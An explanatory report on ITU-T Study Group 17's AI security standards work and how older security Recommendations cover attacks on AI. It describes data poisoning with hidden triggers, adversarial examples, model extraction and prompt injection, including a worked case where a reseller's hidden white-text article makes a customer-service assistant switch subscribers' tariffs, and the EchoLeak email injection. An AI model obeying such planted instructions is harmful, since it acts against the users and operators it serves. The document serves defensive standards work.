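# Security standards for AI and machine learning at ITU-T Study Group 17

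## What is Study Group 17, and what does "confidence and security in ICTs" mean?

Study Group 17 (SG17) is the committee of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) that writes security standards for telecommunications and information technology. Its best-known standard is X.509, which defines the format of the digital certificates that web browsers use to check that they have reached the right site. SG17 also works on cloud services, mobile phones, connected cars, spam, digital identity and quantum cryptography. In December 2025 it agreed to create Question 16/17, a unit for the security of artificial intelligence.

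### The ITU and its study groups

The ITU is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. It dates from 1865 and has 194 Member States, along with more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). One of its three Sectors manages radio spectrum and satellite orbits, and another helps developing countries build networks. The third, ITU-T, writes technical standards called Recommendations, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

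At the top of the structure, the governments of the Member States meet every four years in a Plenipotentiary Conference, which decides what the ITU as a whole will work on. ITU-T also holds its own meeting every four years, the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA), which sets up the study groups and assigns their subjects. Between assemblies, an advisory group, TSAG, reviews changes to that programme. The Telecommunication Standardization Bureau, a permanent office under an elected Director, runs the procedures. The Geneva version of WTSA Resolution 1 (ITU, 2022) contains the rules for all of this.

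A study group divides its standing work into Questions, each of which is a mandate with a group of experts attached. In a label such as Question 8/17, the number after the slash is the study group's. Question 8/17 covers cloud security, and Question 15/17 covers quantum key distribution. To create a Question between assemblies, a study group reaches consensus on a text and sends it to TSAG, which either adopts it or returns it with suggested changes. If the subject has policy or regulatory implications, Member States then have two months to reply, and 70% of the replies must favour the Question. A study group may start work on a new Question before this procedure ends.

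The level below the Question is the work item, a single draft text that the study group has agreed to develop. Each work item has a provisional name until it is finished. For example, Recommendation X.1753, on data security using machine learning, began as "X.gdsml". Names that begin with "XSTR" are for technical reports. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2025) of SG17's December 2025 meeting reports that the group accepted 55 of the 65 proposed new work items.

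Companies and universities can take part without going through a government. A company may join as a Sector Member, with access to the whole of ITU-T, or as an Associate of one study group. Universities have their own category of membership, and a study group can also invite outside experts. Amazon, Thales, Cognizant and Zscaler were new Sector Members at the December 2025 meeting, which drew a record 408 participants from 54 countries.

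Far fewer countries supply the drafts. The same summary lists 221 written contributions, of which China accounted for 84.5 and the Republic of Korea for 75.5, together 72% of the total. The United Kingdom accounted for 9 and the United States for 4. These figures show who drafts the texts, but they are a poorer guide to who can block one, because a single government's objection is enough under the slower of the two approval routes.

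### From Action Line C5 to Resolution 130

ITU documents usually describe this work as "building confidence and security in the use of ICTs" (information and communication technologies) rather than simply as "cybersecurity". The phrase comes from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a United Nations summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The summit divided its plan into numbered "action lines", and the phrase is the title of the fifth, Action Line C5. The Tunis Agenda, one of the summit's closing documents, named the ITU as moderator and facilitator for C5. The ITU's *WSIS Action Lines Roadmaps C2, C4, C5, C6* (2025) describes the ITU as the sole facilitator.

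A facilitator convenes and reports, but it has no power over the other bodies that work on the same subject, and C5 by itself gives the ITU no authority to write standards. The ITU's working mandate comes from its member governments in Resolution 130 of the Plenipotentiary Conference, whose title contains the same phrase and calls for "strengthening the role of ITU" in that work. The conference first adopted the resolution at Marrakesh in 2002, before the summit, and has revised it five times since, beginning at Antalya in 2006, the first such conference after Tunis. The latest publicly available revision is from the Bucharest conference (ITU, 2022).

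Resolution 130 does not define its central phrase and refers to Resolution 181 (2010) for terminology. Its contents still give a fair idea of the meaning, since they cover threats to networks and devices, national teams that respond to computer incidents, spam, the protection of personal data, training for security staff, and basic precautions for ordinary users. "Security" here means the protection of systems, while "confidence" refers to the conditions under which people are willing to use them, which is why texts on parental controls or age checks appear in the programme of a technical security group. Brazil's *Revision to Resolution 130* (2022) apparently proposed shortening the resolution's title to "Cybersecurity", but the conference kept the long phrase.

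In the part most relevant to SG17, the conference instructs the Director of the standardization bureau to intensify work in the existing study groups on present and future threats, taking new technologies into account, through Recommendations, supplements and technical reports. The instruction expressly allows this work to begin before a Question is approved. Another clause calls for the ITU to maintain an inventory of security initiatives, building on SG17's roadmap of security standards and its compendium of security texts, both revised by the group in December 2025. The conference also asked the ITU to keep in mind the need to avoid duplicating other organizations' work. These instructions all bind the ITU's own officials, while Member States are only "invited" to act.

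The resolution's fifth decision limits the ITU's role in cybersecurity. The ITU is to spend its resources on the areas of cybersecurity within its core mandate, "notably the technical and development spheres". It is to stay out of areas related to how Member States apply legal or policy principles on national defence, national security, content and cybercrime, which the text treats as matters of sovereign right. The ITU may still develop technical recommendations that reduce vulnerabilities in ICT infrastructure.

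Some AI cases fall clearly on one side of this boundary. Protecting a model's training data from tampering is permitted technical work. A rule about which political statements a chatbot may make would concern content, and a rule on military uses of AI would concern defence, so both would be excluded. Other cases are open to argument, because the exclusion covers states' legal and policy choices but not every technique that touches content. For example, SG17 has brought guidelines for digital watermarking close to approval. Watermarking is a technical method, but governments may later use it to enforce rules on content.

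The 2022 text of Resolution 130 does not mention artificial intelligence. SG17's authority to work on AI rests on the text's general references to new and emerging technologies, which are broad enough to cover it. The Member States met again in Doha in November 2026. Gibson (2026) reported in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that the priorities they agreed there included the secure and interoperable use of AI and support for international AI standards. The provisional Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions, are open only to authorized ITU users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Any statement about the scope of Resolution 130 should therefore specify that it refers to the 2022 text.

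### Recommendations, supplements and technical reports

SG17 publishes several kinds of text under similar-looking codes, but their status differs considerably. A Recommendation is normative. It sets out what an implementer should do, and a buyer or regulator can cite it as a standard. Resolution 1 formally defines a Recommendation as an answer to all or part of a Question. An annex to a Recommendation normally has the same status as the main text.

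A supplement bears the number of the Recommendation it accompanies, but under Resolution 1 it is not an integral part of that Recommendation and does not have equivalent status. It typically contains background, examples or advice on implementation. A technical report is even further removed from a Recommendation. It is a separate informative document that surveys a problem or prepares for later standards, and it contains no requirements, so no product can comply with it. The ITU publishes Recommendations in all six of its official languages, but a study group may decide to issue a report in English only.

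The difference matters especially for AI, because much of SG17's early output on AI consists of technical reports, the weaker form. Of the seven technical reports the group completed in December 2025, three deal with AI security: one on standardization strategy, one on security evaluation, and one on threats to connected devices that run AI.

### How a draft becomes a Recommendation

A Recommendation can be approved through one of two processes and has the same final status either way. Drafts that have policy or regulatory implications, or whose scope is in doubt, go by default through the traditional approval process (TAP), in which the ITU formally consults governments. Other drafts go through the quicker alternative approval process (AAP). The members present at a study group meeting can move a draft from one process to the other by consensus.

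SG17 leans towards TAP, although AAP is the natural choice in many technical fields. A count of the intended routes marked in the meeting summary for the 55 new work items of December 2025 gives 23 for TAP, 14 for AAP and 18 for texts that are not Recommendations. The AI drafts are also split between TAP and AAP. Guidelines on protecting the data of large language models are to follow TAP, while requirements for "embodied" AI (AI in robots and similar machines) are to follow AAP.

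The TAP runs as follows in the 2022 text of Resolution 1. SG17 now applies the revision made by the 2024 assembly.

1. A meeting of the study group, or of one of its working parties, judges that a draft is mature. The draft is then "determined", and from this point nobody can switch it to the other route.
2. The Director announces that the next meeting will consider approval. Member States and Sector Members must receive this notice, with a summary of the draft, at least three months before the meeting. The full text must reach them at least one month before.
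3. The Director asks the Member States whether the study group may go ahead. Only Member States may answer, and the consultation closes seven working days before the meeting. The draft proceeds if at least 70% of the replies support it, or if there are no replies.
4. The study group discusses the text and may amend it in response to written contributions, to comments from the consultation, or to liaison statements, the formal letters that standards bodies send one another. The delegations of the Member States then decide, and their decision must be unopposed.
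5. The Director announces the result by circular within four weeks.

Steps 3 and 4 set very different thresholds. Only replies count in the consultation, so if ten governments reply and seven say yes, the draft moves on even though 184 others have not answered. At the meeting, one government can block it. A delegation with milder doubts can abstain, or let the text pass and have its reservation printed in a note attached to the Recommendation. It can also ask for more time, which gives its government four weeks after the meeting to lodge a formal objection. If a study group cannot agree, the draft may go to the next WTSA, where Member States can vote. Companies may submit text and argue for it throughout, but they have no say in the consultation and cannot block the draft at the meeting.

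This process takes months. SG17 determined twelve drafts on 11 December 2025, and its next ordinary meeting was due to open on 2 June 2026. The group scheduled a separate online session on 9 April for one of the twelve, to avoid waiting until June. That draft is a framework for checking users' ages and shares its wording with an ISO/IEC standard.

The AAP has its own rules, set out in Recommendation A.8. The study group or working party "consents" to a mature draft, and the Director opens a "last call" for comments. If nobody raises a point of substance, the draft becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. A December 2022 draft revision of A.8 set the last call at four weeks from the Director's announcement and addressed it to both Member States and Sector Members. The edition now in force, from January 2024, does not modify the process, according to ITU's summary (2024). The AAP was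 intended to be fast from the start. Light Reading's *ITU Speeds Standards Process*, published when the AAP was introduced in about 2001, gives four weeks from the notice of last call as the shortest possible time.

If a text receives substantive comments, it goes back to the experts, who try to resolve them. The revised text then goes out for "additional review" or returns to a study group meeting. Non-governmental bodies can also object in writing at this stage. In 2010, the engineers' association IEEE commented on a draft Ethernet standard through its *ITU-T AAP comment submission form* (2010), which has a box for "We do not support this text" and space for the reasons. A consented draft can still move to TAP if a member shows that it has policy implications, which gives governments a way to recover their veto.

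Supplements and technical reports need neither procedure and are finished once the study group "agrees" them. The table lists the four words, with one text for each from SG17's December 2025 meeting.

| Word | What has happened | What comes next | Number of texts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined | The group judged a TAP draft mature | Consultation of Member States, then a decision at a meeting | 12 | Implementation guidelines for digital watermarking (X.2210) |
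| Consented | The group judged an AAP draft mature | Last call for comments | 13 | Telebiometric authentication using speaker recognition (X.1097) |
| Agreed | The group finished a text without requirements | Publication | 12 | Security evaluation of AI technology (XSTR.se-AI) |
| Approved | A draft became a Recommendation | Publication, and later revision if needed | 10 | Data security using machine learning in big data infrastructure (X.1753) |

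Determined and consented drafts often already have their final numbers, so they are easy to mistake for standards in force. For example, a supplier who advertised conformity with X.2210 in January 2026 would have been citing a draft that any one government could still stop.

### The main attacks on AI systems

Resolution 130 protects the ITU's technical work on "vulnerabilities", and AI systems have some that firewalls and certificates do not address. A model learns its behaviour from its training data and responds to whatever text, image or sound it receives. An attacker can manipulate the model through either its training data or its inputs, without breaking into a computer. Five kinds of attack recur throughout the standards on AI security.

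*Data poisoning* means corrupting training data so that the model misbehaves. A spammer might use a thousand fake accounts to mark junk mail as legitimate, until a filter that learns from these reports starts to let it through. A more careful attacker plants examples that change the model's behaviour only when a chosen word or image appears, so the model seems normal in tests.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. A few stickers on a stop sign, which a human driver would ignore, can cause an image classifier to label it a speed limit sign. The attack happens once the model is in use, so it can work even if the training data is sound.

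*Prompt injection* hides instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes. Suppose an assistant summarizes a user's email, and one message contains a line in white text with instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. The model receives its operator's instructions and the stranger's message as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attack can do more damage when the assistant can do more, so it matters most for AI agents, which plan and take actions through software tools with little human direction.

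*Model extraction* means copying a model's behaviour or its parameters, the numbers produced by training. A competitor could send a paid translation service several hundred thousand sentences and train a cheaper model on the translations. An intruder could also steal the parameter files from a server, which is ordinary data theft and calls for the usual security controls.

The last kind of attack *infers private training data* from the model's answers. Models tend to give more confident answers about records in their training data, so someone who has a patient's details may be able to work out whether that patient's record was used to train a hospital's model, which could reveal an illness. Language models sometimes even reproduce their training text word for word, including names and telephone numbers.

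## How much of AI security do the older ICT security Recommendations already cover?

SG17's older Recommendations deal well with the accounts, servers, links and files around an AI system. They apply to a stolen password or a tampered download whether the system is a chatbot or payroll software. They offer much less protection when someone corrupts the model or manipulates it into misusing its legitimate permissions.

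An example helps show which parts of AI security the older Recommendations cover. Suppose a mobile operator runs a customer-service assistant built on a language model. An outside developer supplies the model, and the operator trains it further on past customer conversations and runs it on rented cloud servers. Subscribers log in to the operator's app and ask questions. The assistant looks up articles in a knowledge base, some written by resellers of the operator's tariffs. It can also change a subscriber's tariff by sending a command to the billing system.

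In December 2025, SG17 opened a work item (X.sreg-ICS) on security requirements for "intelligent customer services", which is almost exactly this kind of product. Until SG17 finishes the draft, the operator has to work mainly from Recommendations that predate such assistants or do not deal with them specifically.

### X.800 and X.805: the security architecture

X.800, ITU's *Security Architecture for Open Systems Interconnection for CCITT Applications* (1991), supplied much of the vocabulary. It defines five basic services: authentication, access control, data confidentiality, data integrity and non-repudiation (evidence that prevents someone from later denying that they sent or received a message). According to ITU's manual *Security in Telecommunications and Information Technology*, drafted in 2009, there was wide disagreement before X.800 about what these services were and what each should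 do.

Three of the definitions matter especially for AI. Access control is the prevention of unauthorized use of a resource, including its use "in an unauthorized manner". Data integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed the data without authority. Data origin authentication confirms that data comes from the claimed source. A false or malicious article can satisfy the last two definitions, as long as it comes from its stated author and nobody has changed it.

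X.800 covers only the communication path between systems, not security measures inside the systems at either end, where a language model runs. It is also not a basis for judging whether a product conforms.

X.805 extends these ideas to whole networks. ITU's *Security architecture for systems providing end-to-end communications* (2003) is still in force in its first edition, and ITU uses it as the foundation of a security framework for digital financial services. X.805 divides a network in two ways:

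- **Three layers of equipment and services.** The infrastructure layer consists of routers, servers and the links between them. The services layer consists of what the operator provides over that equipment, from basic connectivity to messaging. The applications layer contains programs that customers use over the network, such as email.
- **Three planes of activity.** The management plane covers administration and maintenance. The control plane covers the signalling that sets up and changes communications. The end-user plane covers customers' own use of the network and their data.

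Each combination of a layer and a plane forms a module. The table below applies the modules to the assistant. Its numbers follow *ITU-T Recommendation X.805 and its application to NGN* (Zeltsan, 2005), a presentation by the SG17 expert then in charge of the subject.

| Plane | Infrastructure layer | Services layer | Applications layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 1. Technicians update the servers | 4. Staff configure the cloud service | 7. Staff and resellers edit the knowledge base |
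| Control | 2. Routers exchange routing information | 5. The network directs the app to the right server | 8. The assistant sends a tariff change to billing |
| End-user | 3. Subscribers' data crosses the radio links | 6. A mobile data connection carries the chat | 9. A subscriber asks about roaming |

An assessor then examines each module under eight headings, which X.805 calls security dimensions. Five match the services in X.800, and the other three are communication security, availability and privacy. With nine modules, there are 72 cells to check. The next table applies all eight dimensions to module 8, the assistant's commands to the billing system. The third column lists example controls from Zeltsan's slides.

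| Dimension | Purpose | Typical control | Question about the tariff command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Allow only authorized use | Passwords, firewalls | May the assistant change tariffs? |
| Authentication | Confirm identities | Digital certificates | Is the sender really the assistant? |
| Non-repudiation | Keep proof of actions | System logs, digital signatures | Does a record show who sent the command? |
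| Data confidentiality | Prevent unauthorized disclosure | Encryption | Can an outsider read the command? |
| Communication security | Keep traffic between the authorized end points | Virtual private networks | Can anyone divert the command? |
| Data integrity | Prevent unauthorized changes | Digital signatures, anti-virus software | Did the command arrive unaltered? |
| Availability | Keep the system usable | Spare equipment, disaster recovery | Does billing still respond under heavy load? |
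| Privacy | Protect what an observer could infer from network activity | Encryption, hiding of network addresses | Can an observer tell who is changing plans? |

A team does not have to fill in all 72 cells at once. Zeltsan suggests that it could use the top row to assess the management network, use the middle column to assess network services, or take a single module. The method is good at exposing overlooked places, such as an unencrypted link between two internal servers. It lists where to look, but the operator still has to decide how strong each control should be.

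### X.509: what a certificate proves

Several of the cells above depend on digital certificates, whose format X.509 defines. A certificate ties a name to a cryptographic key. For the operator's chat server, it works like this:

1. The operator generates two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone.
2. A certification authority, an organization that the makers of phones and browsers trust, checks that the operator controls the server's name. It then signs a certificate containing the name, the public key and an expiry date.
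3. When a subscriber opens the chat, the app receives the certificate. It checks the authority's signature, the name and the date, and it may also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate.
4. The server signs fresh data with its private key, which proves that it is the certificate's rightful holder and has not merely copied it. The app and the server then agree on keys to encrypt the conversation.

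The same method protects files. The model's developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the model file and sign it. If an intruder changes even one parameter in transit, the fingerprint no longer matches and the operator's check fails.

A certificate can therefore establish that the operator is connected to the right server, or that a file came unaltered from the right company, but not what the server will do next or how the model in the file behaves. SG17's newer drafts on identity for AI agents have the same limit wherever they rely on certificates.

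### X.1051, X.1631 and X.1601: controls for operators and clouds

X.1051 is a catalogue of security controls for telecommunications organizations, published as common text with ISO/IEC 27011. The edition in force, ITU's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2023), contains 107 controls. Of these, 93 come from ISO/IEC 27002, the catalogue that organizations in every industry use, and 14 are specific to telecoms.

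Many of the 107 controls apply directly to the assistant. Control 8.2 covers privileged access rights, such as those of staff who can edit the knowledge base. Control 5.21 covers supply chain security, 8.8 covers technical vulnerabilities, and 8.16 covers monitoring. Among the telecom additions, 5.41 covers the response to denial-of-service attacks, which could include a flood of very long questions that keeps the model busy. Control 8.35 covers how users can verify the carrier, which would help subscribers recognize a fake assistant. None of the control titles mentions AI, and an operator has to work out for itself what "monitoring activities" should mean for a chatbot.

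X.1631 serves a similar purpose for cloud services and is common text with ISO/IEC 27017. SG17 approved the revised edition on 11 December 2025, and the ISO/IEC version came out in August 2026. The ITU lists its edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), as in force but restricts the full text to account holders. The public summary describes it as guidance for both cloud service customers and providers.

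According to *ISO/IEC 27017* (2026) by the consultancy IsecT, the ISO/IEC edition adds four cloud-specific controls to the 93 general ones. Two cover how the parties to a cloud service share and agree on responsibilities. The third separates customers who use the same physical machines, so that another company's software cannot reach the operator's chat records. The fourth is meant to detect and prevent unauthorized use of cloud services, for example by employees who paste subscriber data into a chatbot their employer has not approved.

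IsecT also criticizes the standard for assuming that a cloud service has one provider and one customer, when real services often involve a chain of suppliers. This criticism applies to AI too, since the assistant involves a model developer, a cloud provider, the operator and its resellers, and perhaps a contractor who connects the parts. If a subscriber ends up on the wrong tariff, an agreement between the operator and the cloud provider may not specify who was responsible for preventing it.

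X.1601, the ITU's 2015 security framework for cloud computing, starts from threats, whereas the other two start from controls. ITU's *Cloud computing* reproduces its three-step method. An organization first identifies which of the listed threats and challenges apply to its service. It then selects the security capabilities that could counter them, and turns those capabilities into specific controls, policies and procedures. The Recommendation has 14 groups of capabilities to choose from, including identity management, interface security and supply chain security.

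The worked example in X.1601, a file storage service for individual users, marks data leakage and insecure access as relevant but leaves "misappropriation of intellectual property" blank. The assistant would need that line marked, because a competitor may want to copy the model. Several other lines also apply, including loss of governance and ambiguity about who is responsible. The list has no line for a service that follows instructions hidden in its own documents, so the method would not lead an operator to consider that threat.

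### The X.1500 series and X.2105: known flaws and suppliers

The X.1500 series helps organizations exchange information about vulnerabilities. Several of its Recommendations adopt schemes that the security industry already used. X.1520 covers CVE, which gives each publicly known flaw in a product its own number. X.1521 covers CVSS, a method for scoring a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and X.1524 covers CWE, a catalogue of the underlying types of mistake.

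If a researcher finds a flaw in the software that runs the assistant's model, the CVE number gives the operator, its supplier and its scanning tools a shared identifier for it. The operator can then check whether it has the affected version and install the fix. The CVE system works best when a flaw belongs to a particular product and has a definite fix.

The CWE and CVE systems can accommodate some flaws specific to AI. CWE now has an entry, CWE-1427, for software that fails to neutralize untrusted input to a language model, and a prompt injection flaw in an individual product can receive a CVE number. But the supplier's fix usually blocks only one route to the model, which still tends to follow instructions in its input.

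ITU reports that in June 2026 SG17 discontinued two drafts in the series on exchanging threat information, X.stie and X.taeii. Their titles closely resemble those of STIX and TAXII, two established formats maintained by the standards consortium OASIS.

X.2105, *Security threats targeting the software supply chain* (ITU, 2026), is the newest of these Recommendations. SG17 approved it at the same June meeting, and it is in force in a prepublished version. Its public summary describes a classification of threats to open-source and closed-source software during development, building and distribution. Each threat has an index entry that other standards can cite.

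This covers attacks on the assistant's ordinary code, such as a malicious update to a library that the chat server uses. The summary does not mention trained models or training data. SG17 has taken up the wider subject in a separate new work item on supply chain security for AI systems in telecommunications organizations.

### Eight attacks on the assistant

The table below pairs each of eight attacks with the closest older control. "Stops" means that the control stops the attack if the operator has put it in place and maintains it. The verdicts are judgements about this example, and a different assistant could do better or worse.

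| Attack | Closest older control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses an employee's stolen password to rewrite the knowledge base | X.1051 controls 8.2 (privileged access) and 8.5 (secure authentication) | Stops it, if login requires more than a password |
| An intruder exploits a known flaw in the server software | X.1500 series; X.1051 control 8.8 (technical vulnerabilities) | Stops it once the operator installs the correction |
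| An intruder replaces the model file during delivery | Signature checked with an X.509 certificate | Stops it |
| A competitor copies the model by asking it questions | X.1051 control 8.16 (monitoring) | Helps in part |
| A subscriber gets the assistant to reveal details from other people's conversations | X.1051 controls 8.10 (deletion) and 8.11 (masking) | Helps in part |
| An outsider poisons the developer's training data, and the developer signs the resulting model | X.2105; X.509 signature | Misses it |
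| A fraudster adds odd characters to a message so that a trained fraud filter lets it through | X.1051 controls 8.7 (malware) and 8.26 (application security) | Misses it |
| A reseller hides instructions to the assistant in a help article | X.1051 controls 5.15 (access control) and 5.18 (access rights) | Misses the injection, but can limit the damage |

The older controls work in the first three rows because each attack breaks a rule that a computer can check. The thief lacks a second login factor, the vulnerable software has a known version number, and the replaced file has the wrong fingerprint.

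Model extraction is harder to stop because each question may be legitimate on its own. Monitoring can reveal accounts that send unusually many questions, and the operator can limit how many each account may send. If the limit is 1,000 questions per day and a competitor needs 300,000 answers, one account would need 300 days, but 300 accounts could finish in a day. The limit still has some value under X.800, which calls for controls that make improperly obtaining data cost more than the data is worth.

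For private data, the timing of the control matters a lot. If the operator removes names and telephone numbers from conversations before training, the model cannot memorize them from those conversations, but automatic masking tends to miss some details, such as a medical problem that a subscriber mentions while explaining a late payment. Deleting a record after training does not remove its influence on the model's parameters. The privacy dimension of X.805 covers what an observer can learn from network activity, such as a user's location or the websites they have visited, so it is of little use here. Data confidentiality is a closer match, but encryption does not help when the assistant itself discloses the information.

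The fraud filter in the seventh row is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Conventional checks can reject a message that is too long or contains forbidden code. A fraudster's adversarial message passes these checks because it is well-formed text, and the trained filter then misclassifies it.

### Why the older controls miss some attacks

The reseller's attack is the clearest case. The reseller has a valid account and is allowed to upload articles about its own offers. It adds a line in white text to one article, with instructions to move anyone who asks about roaming to its premium tariff, on which it earns a commission. When a subscriber asks about roaming, the assistant retrieves the article, follows the hidden instructions and sends the command to billing.

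The usual checks all pass. The reseller had permission to upload the article, and nobody altered it afterwards. The billing system recognizes the assistant's certificate, and the assistant has permission to change this subscriber's tariff. The command arrives intact over an encrypted link, and the log correctly records that the assistant sent it. All eight questions in module 8 of X.805 can have satisfactory answers while the subscriber pays for a tariff they never requested.

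These checks assume that a system can tell instructions from data. A conventional billing program treats a customer's name as data and stores it without carrying out any commands it might contain. Programmers have sometimes broken this rule by pasting a user's input into a database command, which allows SQL injection. They can reliably prevent this by passing the command and the input to the database separately. A language model has no such separation between its operator's instructions and the reseller's article. Developers can label the two and train the model to respect the labels, but those defences have not proved dependable in tests.

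Telephone networks once had a similar problem, because older long-distance networks sent control tones over the same channel as callers' voices. In the 1960s and 1970s, hobbyists made free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into the receiver. Operators eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. X.805 reflects the same principle, and the ITU's 2009 manual advises designers to isolate events on one security plane from the other planes. The assistant breaks that isolation by design, because it turns what people write into commands to other systems.

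X.805's designers had some confidence that their model was complete. In a 2006 news report reposted by Information Security News, Thanawala, explaining the framework, said that networks face only five threats: the destruction, corruption, removal, disclosure or interruption of information. "There isn't a sixth threat," she added. The reseller's attack fits her list, since an unauthorized change to a subscriber's tariff is a form of corruption. The list holds up well, but X.805 lacks a way to detect that a permitted system is acting on an outsider's instructions.

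On paper, X.800 already covers this case, because its definition of access control includes preventing the use of a resource in an unauthorized manner. That definition could help the operator argue that the reseller had broken its contract, but it doesn't include a test that the computer can apply when the article arrives.

The operator can still limit the damage by restricting the assistant to the logged-in subscriber's account. This protects other subscribers but not the one asking about roaming. A better measure is a confirmation screen outside the model's control, where the subscriber sees the new price and presses a button. An operator could derive this step from control 5.3 in X.1051, on segregation of duties, although the control's title doesn't mention chatbots. In June 2026, SG17 opened a work item on systems that retrieve documents for a language model, the design that the reseller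 exploits.

The poisoned model also exposes the assumption that a correctly signed component will behave as specified. X.800 defines "trusted functionality" as functions perceived to be correct by some criteria, such as those in a security policy. For ordinary software, a reviewer can compare the code with its specification. A signature then shows that the operator has received the reviewed version, although the review cannot guarantee that the software will behave as specified.

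No specification covers how a language model should respond to every possible message, and its behaviour depends on billions of parameters that nobody can read like code. If a developer's tests miss the poisoning, the developer signs the file in good faith. The operator then checks the signature and correctly confirms that the model is exactly the one the developer produced, but that model includes the hidden behaviour.

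The operator could create the same problem itself by retraining the assistant on conversations that subscribers rated as helpful, since people with genuine accounts can submit misleading ratings. An integrity check will find no unauthorized change, because each rating came from someone entitled to give one. Requirements on such risks fit more naturally in X.2211, a draft on AI systems, which SG17 determined in June 2026.

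### Do most breaches still exploit ordinary flaws?

Several well-known cases, however, support the view that these gaps matter little in practice because attackers usually get into AI services through weak passwords, stolen credentials and badly configured databases.

In 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a chatbot service that screened job applicants for McDonald's. They logged in to an administration page with "123456" as both the username and the password. A second flaw let them view other applicants' records by changing a number in a request, and they estimated that the system held up to 64 million records. Neither flaw involved the language model, and X.1051 directly addresses both with its controls on secure authentication and access restriction.

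Criminals used an equally familiar method in August 2025. According to Google's security researchers, they stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. These tokens work much like passwords that one program sends to another.

IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach* report offers similar evidence. Of the 600 organizations it covered, all of which had suffered a breach, 13% reported one involving an AI model or application. Of those, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI. This does not establish that missing access controls caused 97% of the breaches. Nor is the 13% a rate for companies in general, since the sample included only organizations that had been breached.

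EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is evidence on the other side. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot might later disclose internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft corrected the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. The researchers demonstrated that prompt injection could work against a major commercial product, but no theft is known to have occurred.

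These cases make it plausible that ordinary flaws cause most breaches of AI services, but they are too few to prove it. The available counts may also overstate the share of ordinary causes, because a login from a strange location is easier to notice than a valid command from an authorized assistant. In the reseller's case, the operator might record a series of billing complaints without classifying them as a security incident.

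The balance also depends on what an assistant can do. An attacker has little reason to try prompt injection on a chatbot that only answers questions from public help pages, but can make money from it once the chatbot can change tariffs. For the operator in the example, the older controls are still the sensible place to start, since a defence against hidden instructions is of little use if anyone can log in with the password "123456". The operator should add the confirmation screen before it connects the assistant to billing.

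## How did AI security become separate work in Study Group 17?

SG17 had described several of the gaps in its older Recommendations by May 2022, but AI security did not become a fully approved unit of its own until April 2026. Two temporary groups, two workshops and a strategy report came in between. Work sped up in 2025, after AI agents were on the group's agenda.

### The 2022 technical report

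ITU's *Guidelines for security management of using artificial intelligence technology* (XSTR-SEC-AI, 2022) divides the life of an AI product into four phases and assigns threats to each.

| Phase | What happens | Examples of threats |
|---|---|---|
| Design and manufacturing | Developers design, build and test the product | Poisoned or leaked training data, hidden backdoors, flaws in the code, biased algorithms |
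| Deployment and application | An organization installs and uses it | Adversarial examples, model theft, inference of private data, unauthorized access |
| Maintenance and upgrading | Staff correct errors and adapt it to new needs | Security problems that arise from continuous learning, breaches of national law or ethics |
| Abandonment and destruction | The organization destroys the data, the model or the whole system | Leaks of personal data after incomplete destruction |

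The list has no entry for prompt injection, which became a common concern only after ChatGPT appeared six months later.

The report offers countermeasures for several of the threats, but only as advice. An organization can limit how often each customer queries a model, which makes it harder to infer private data or copy the model. It can also run several models for the same task, so that one faulty model does not decide the outcome. The report's section on detecting backdoors, however, contains no method, only the remark that detection is "very challenging".

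The report covers some subjects that are not security in the usual sense. Its list of threats includes biased and unexplainable algorithms as well as poisoned data. The report also sets six objectives for an organization. Only two of them, data security and the ability to trace incidents, are plainly about attackers. The other four are legal compliance, reliable functions under human control, fairness and explainability.

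The distinction matters to anyone writing a test. Suppose a bank's loan model rejects too many applicants from one district because its training data included too few people from there. Nobody has attacked the model, and it may resist every attack in the report. A tester would find the bias by comparing results between groups of applicants, but would look for a security weakness by attacking the model.

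Combining the two makes some sense, because an attacker can unbalance training data on purpose, and a model whose reasoning people can follow is easier to check for backdoors. Legal compliance is harder to defend as a technical objective. It covers "national laws, regulations and social ethics", which differ between countries, so no common test could show that a product meets it.

### Two resolutions and a first group on AI security

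A few months later, in the autumn of 2022, the ITU's highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, adopted its first resolution on AI in Bucharest. Resolution 214 covers AI technologies as they relate to telecommunications and ICTs. It gave the whole ITU an explicit basis for work on AI, which the text of Resolution 130 lacked, but it did not create a unit for AI security.

On 19 February 2024, SG17 held a workshop on the security and privacy of generative AI, which drew more than 270 participants. At the meeting that followed, it set up a correspondence group on AI security, CG-AIsec. Correspondence groups work mainly by email and online meetings, and prepare material for the study group to decide on. According to ITU's list of liaison statements, SG17 announced the new group on 1 March to TSAG, ten other study groups and several outside bodies, including ETSI, the IEEE and the OECD.

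According to ITU's summary of the September 2024 meeting, SG17 kept the group going and planned a series of online sessions for the following winter. Their first priority would be a map of AI work and a roadmap.

In October 2024 the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly met in New Delhi and adopted Resolution 101, its own resolution on AI standards in support of telecommunications and ICTs. The assembly also set the study groups' mandates for the next four years, as eTrade for all's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* reported. SG17 began that period with AI security still spread among its existing Questions, chiefly Question 7/17 on secure application services.

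### The strategy group and the July 2025 workshop

In April 2025, SG17 renamed its correspondence group CG-AISEC-STRAT and asked it to write a strategy. The terms of reference in ITU's *LS/i on the establishment of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2025) required the group to assess SG17's strengths and weaknesses, map AI security work inside and outside the ITU, make "concrete recommendations", and propose ways of promoting the strategy to other standards bodies. The group's four convenors came from China Unicom, the French company Thales, the Chinese research academy CAICT and South Africa's research council, CSIR.

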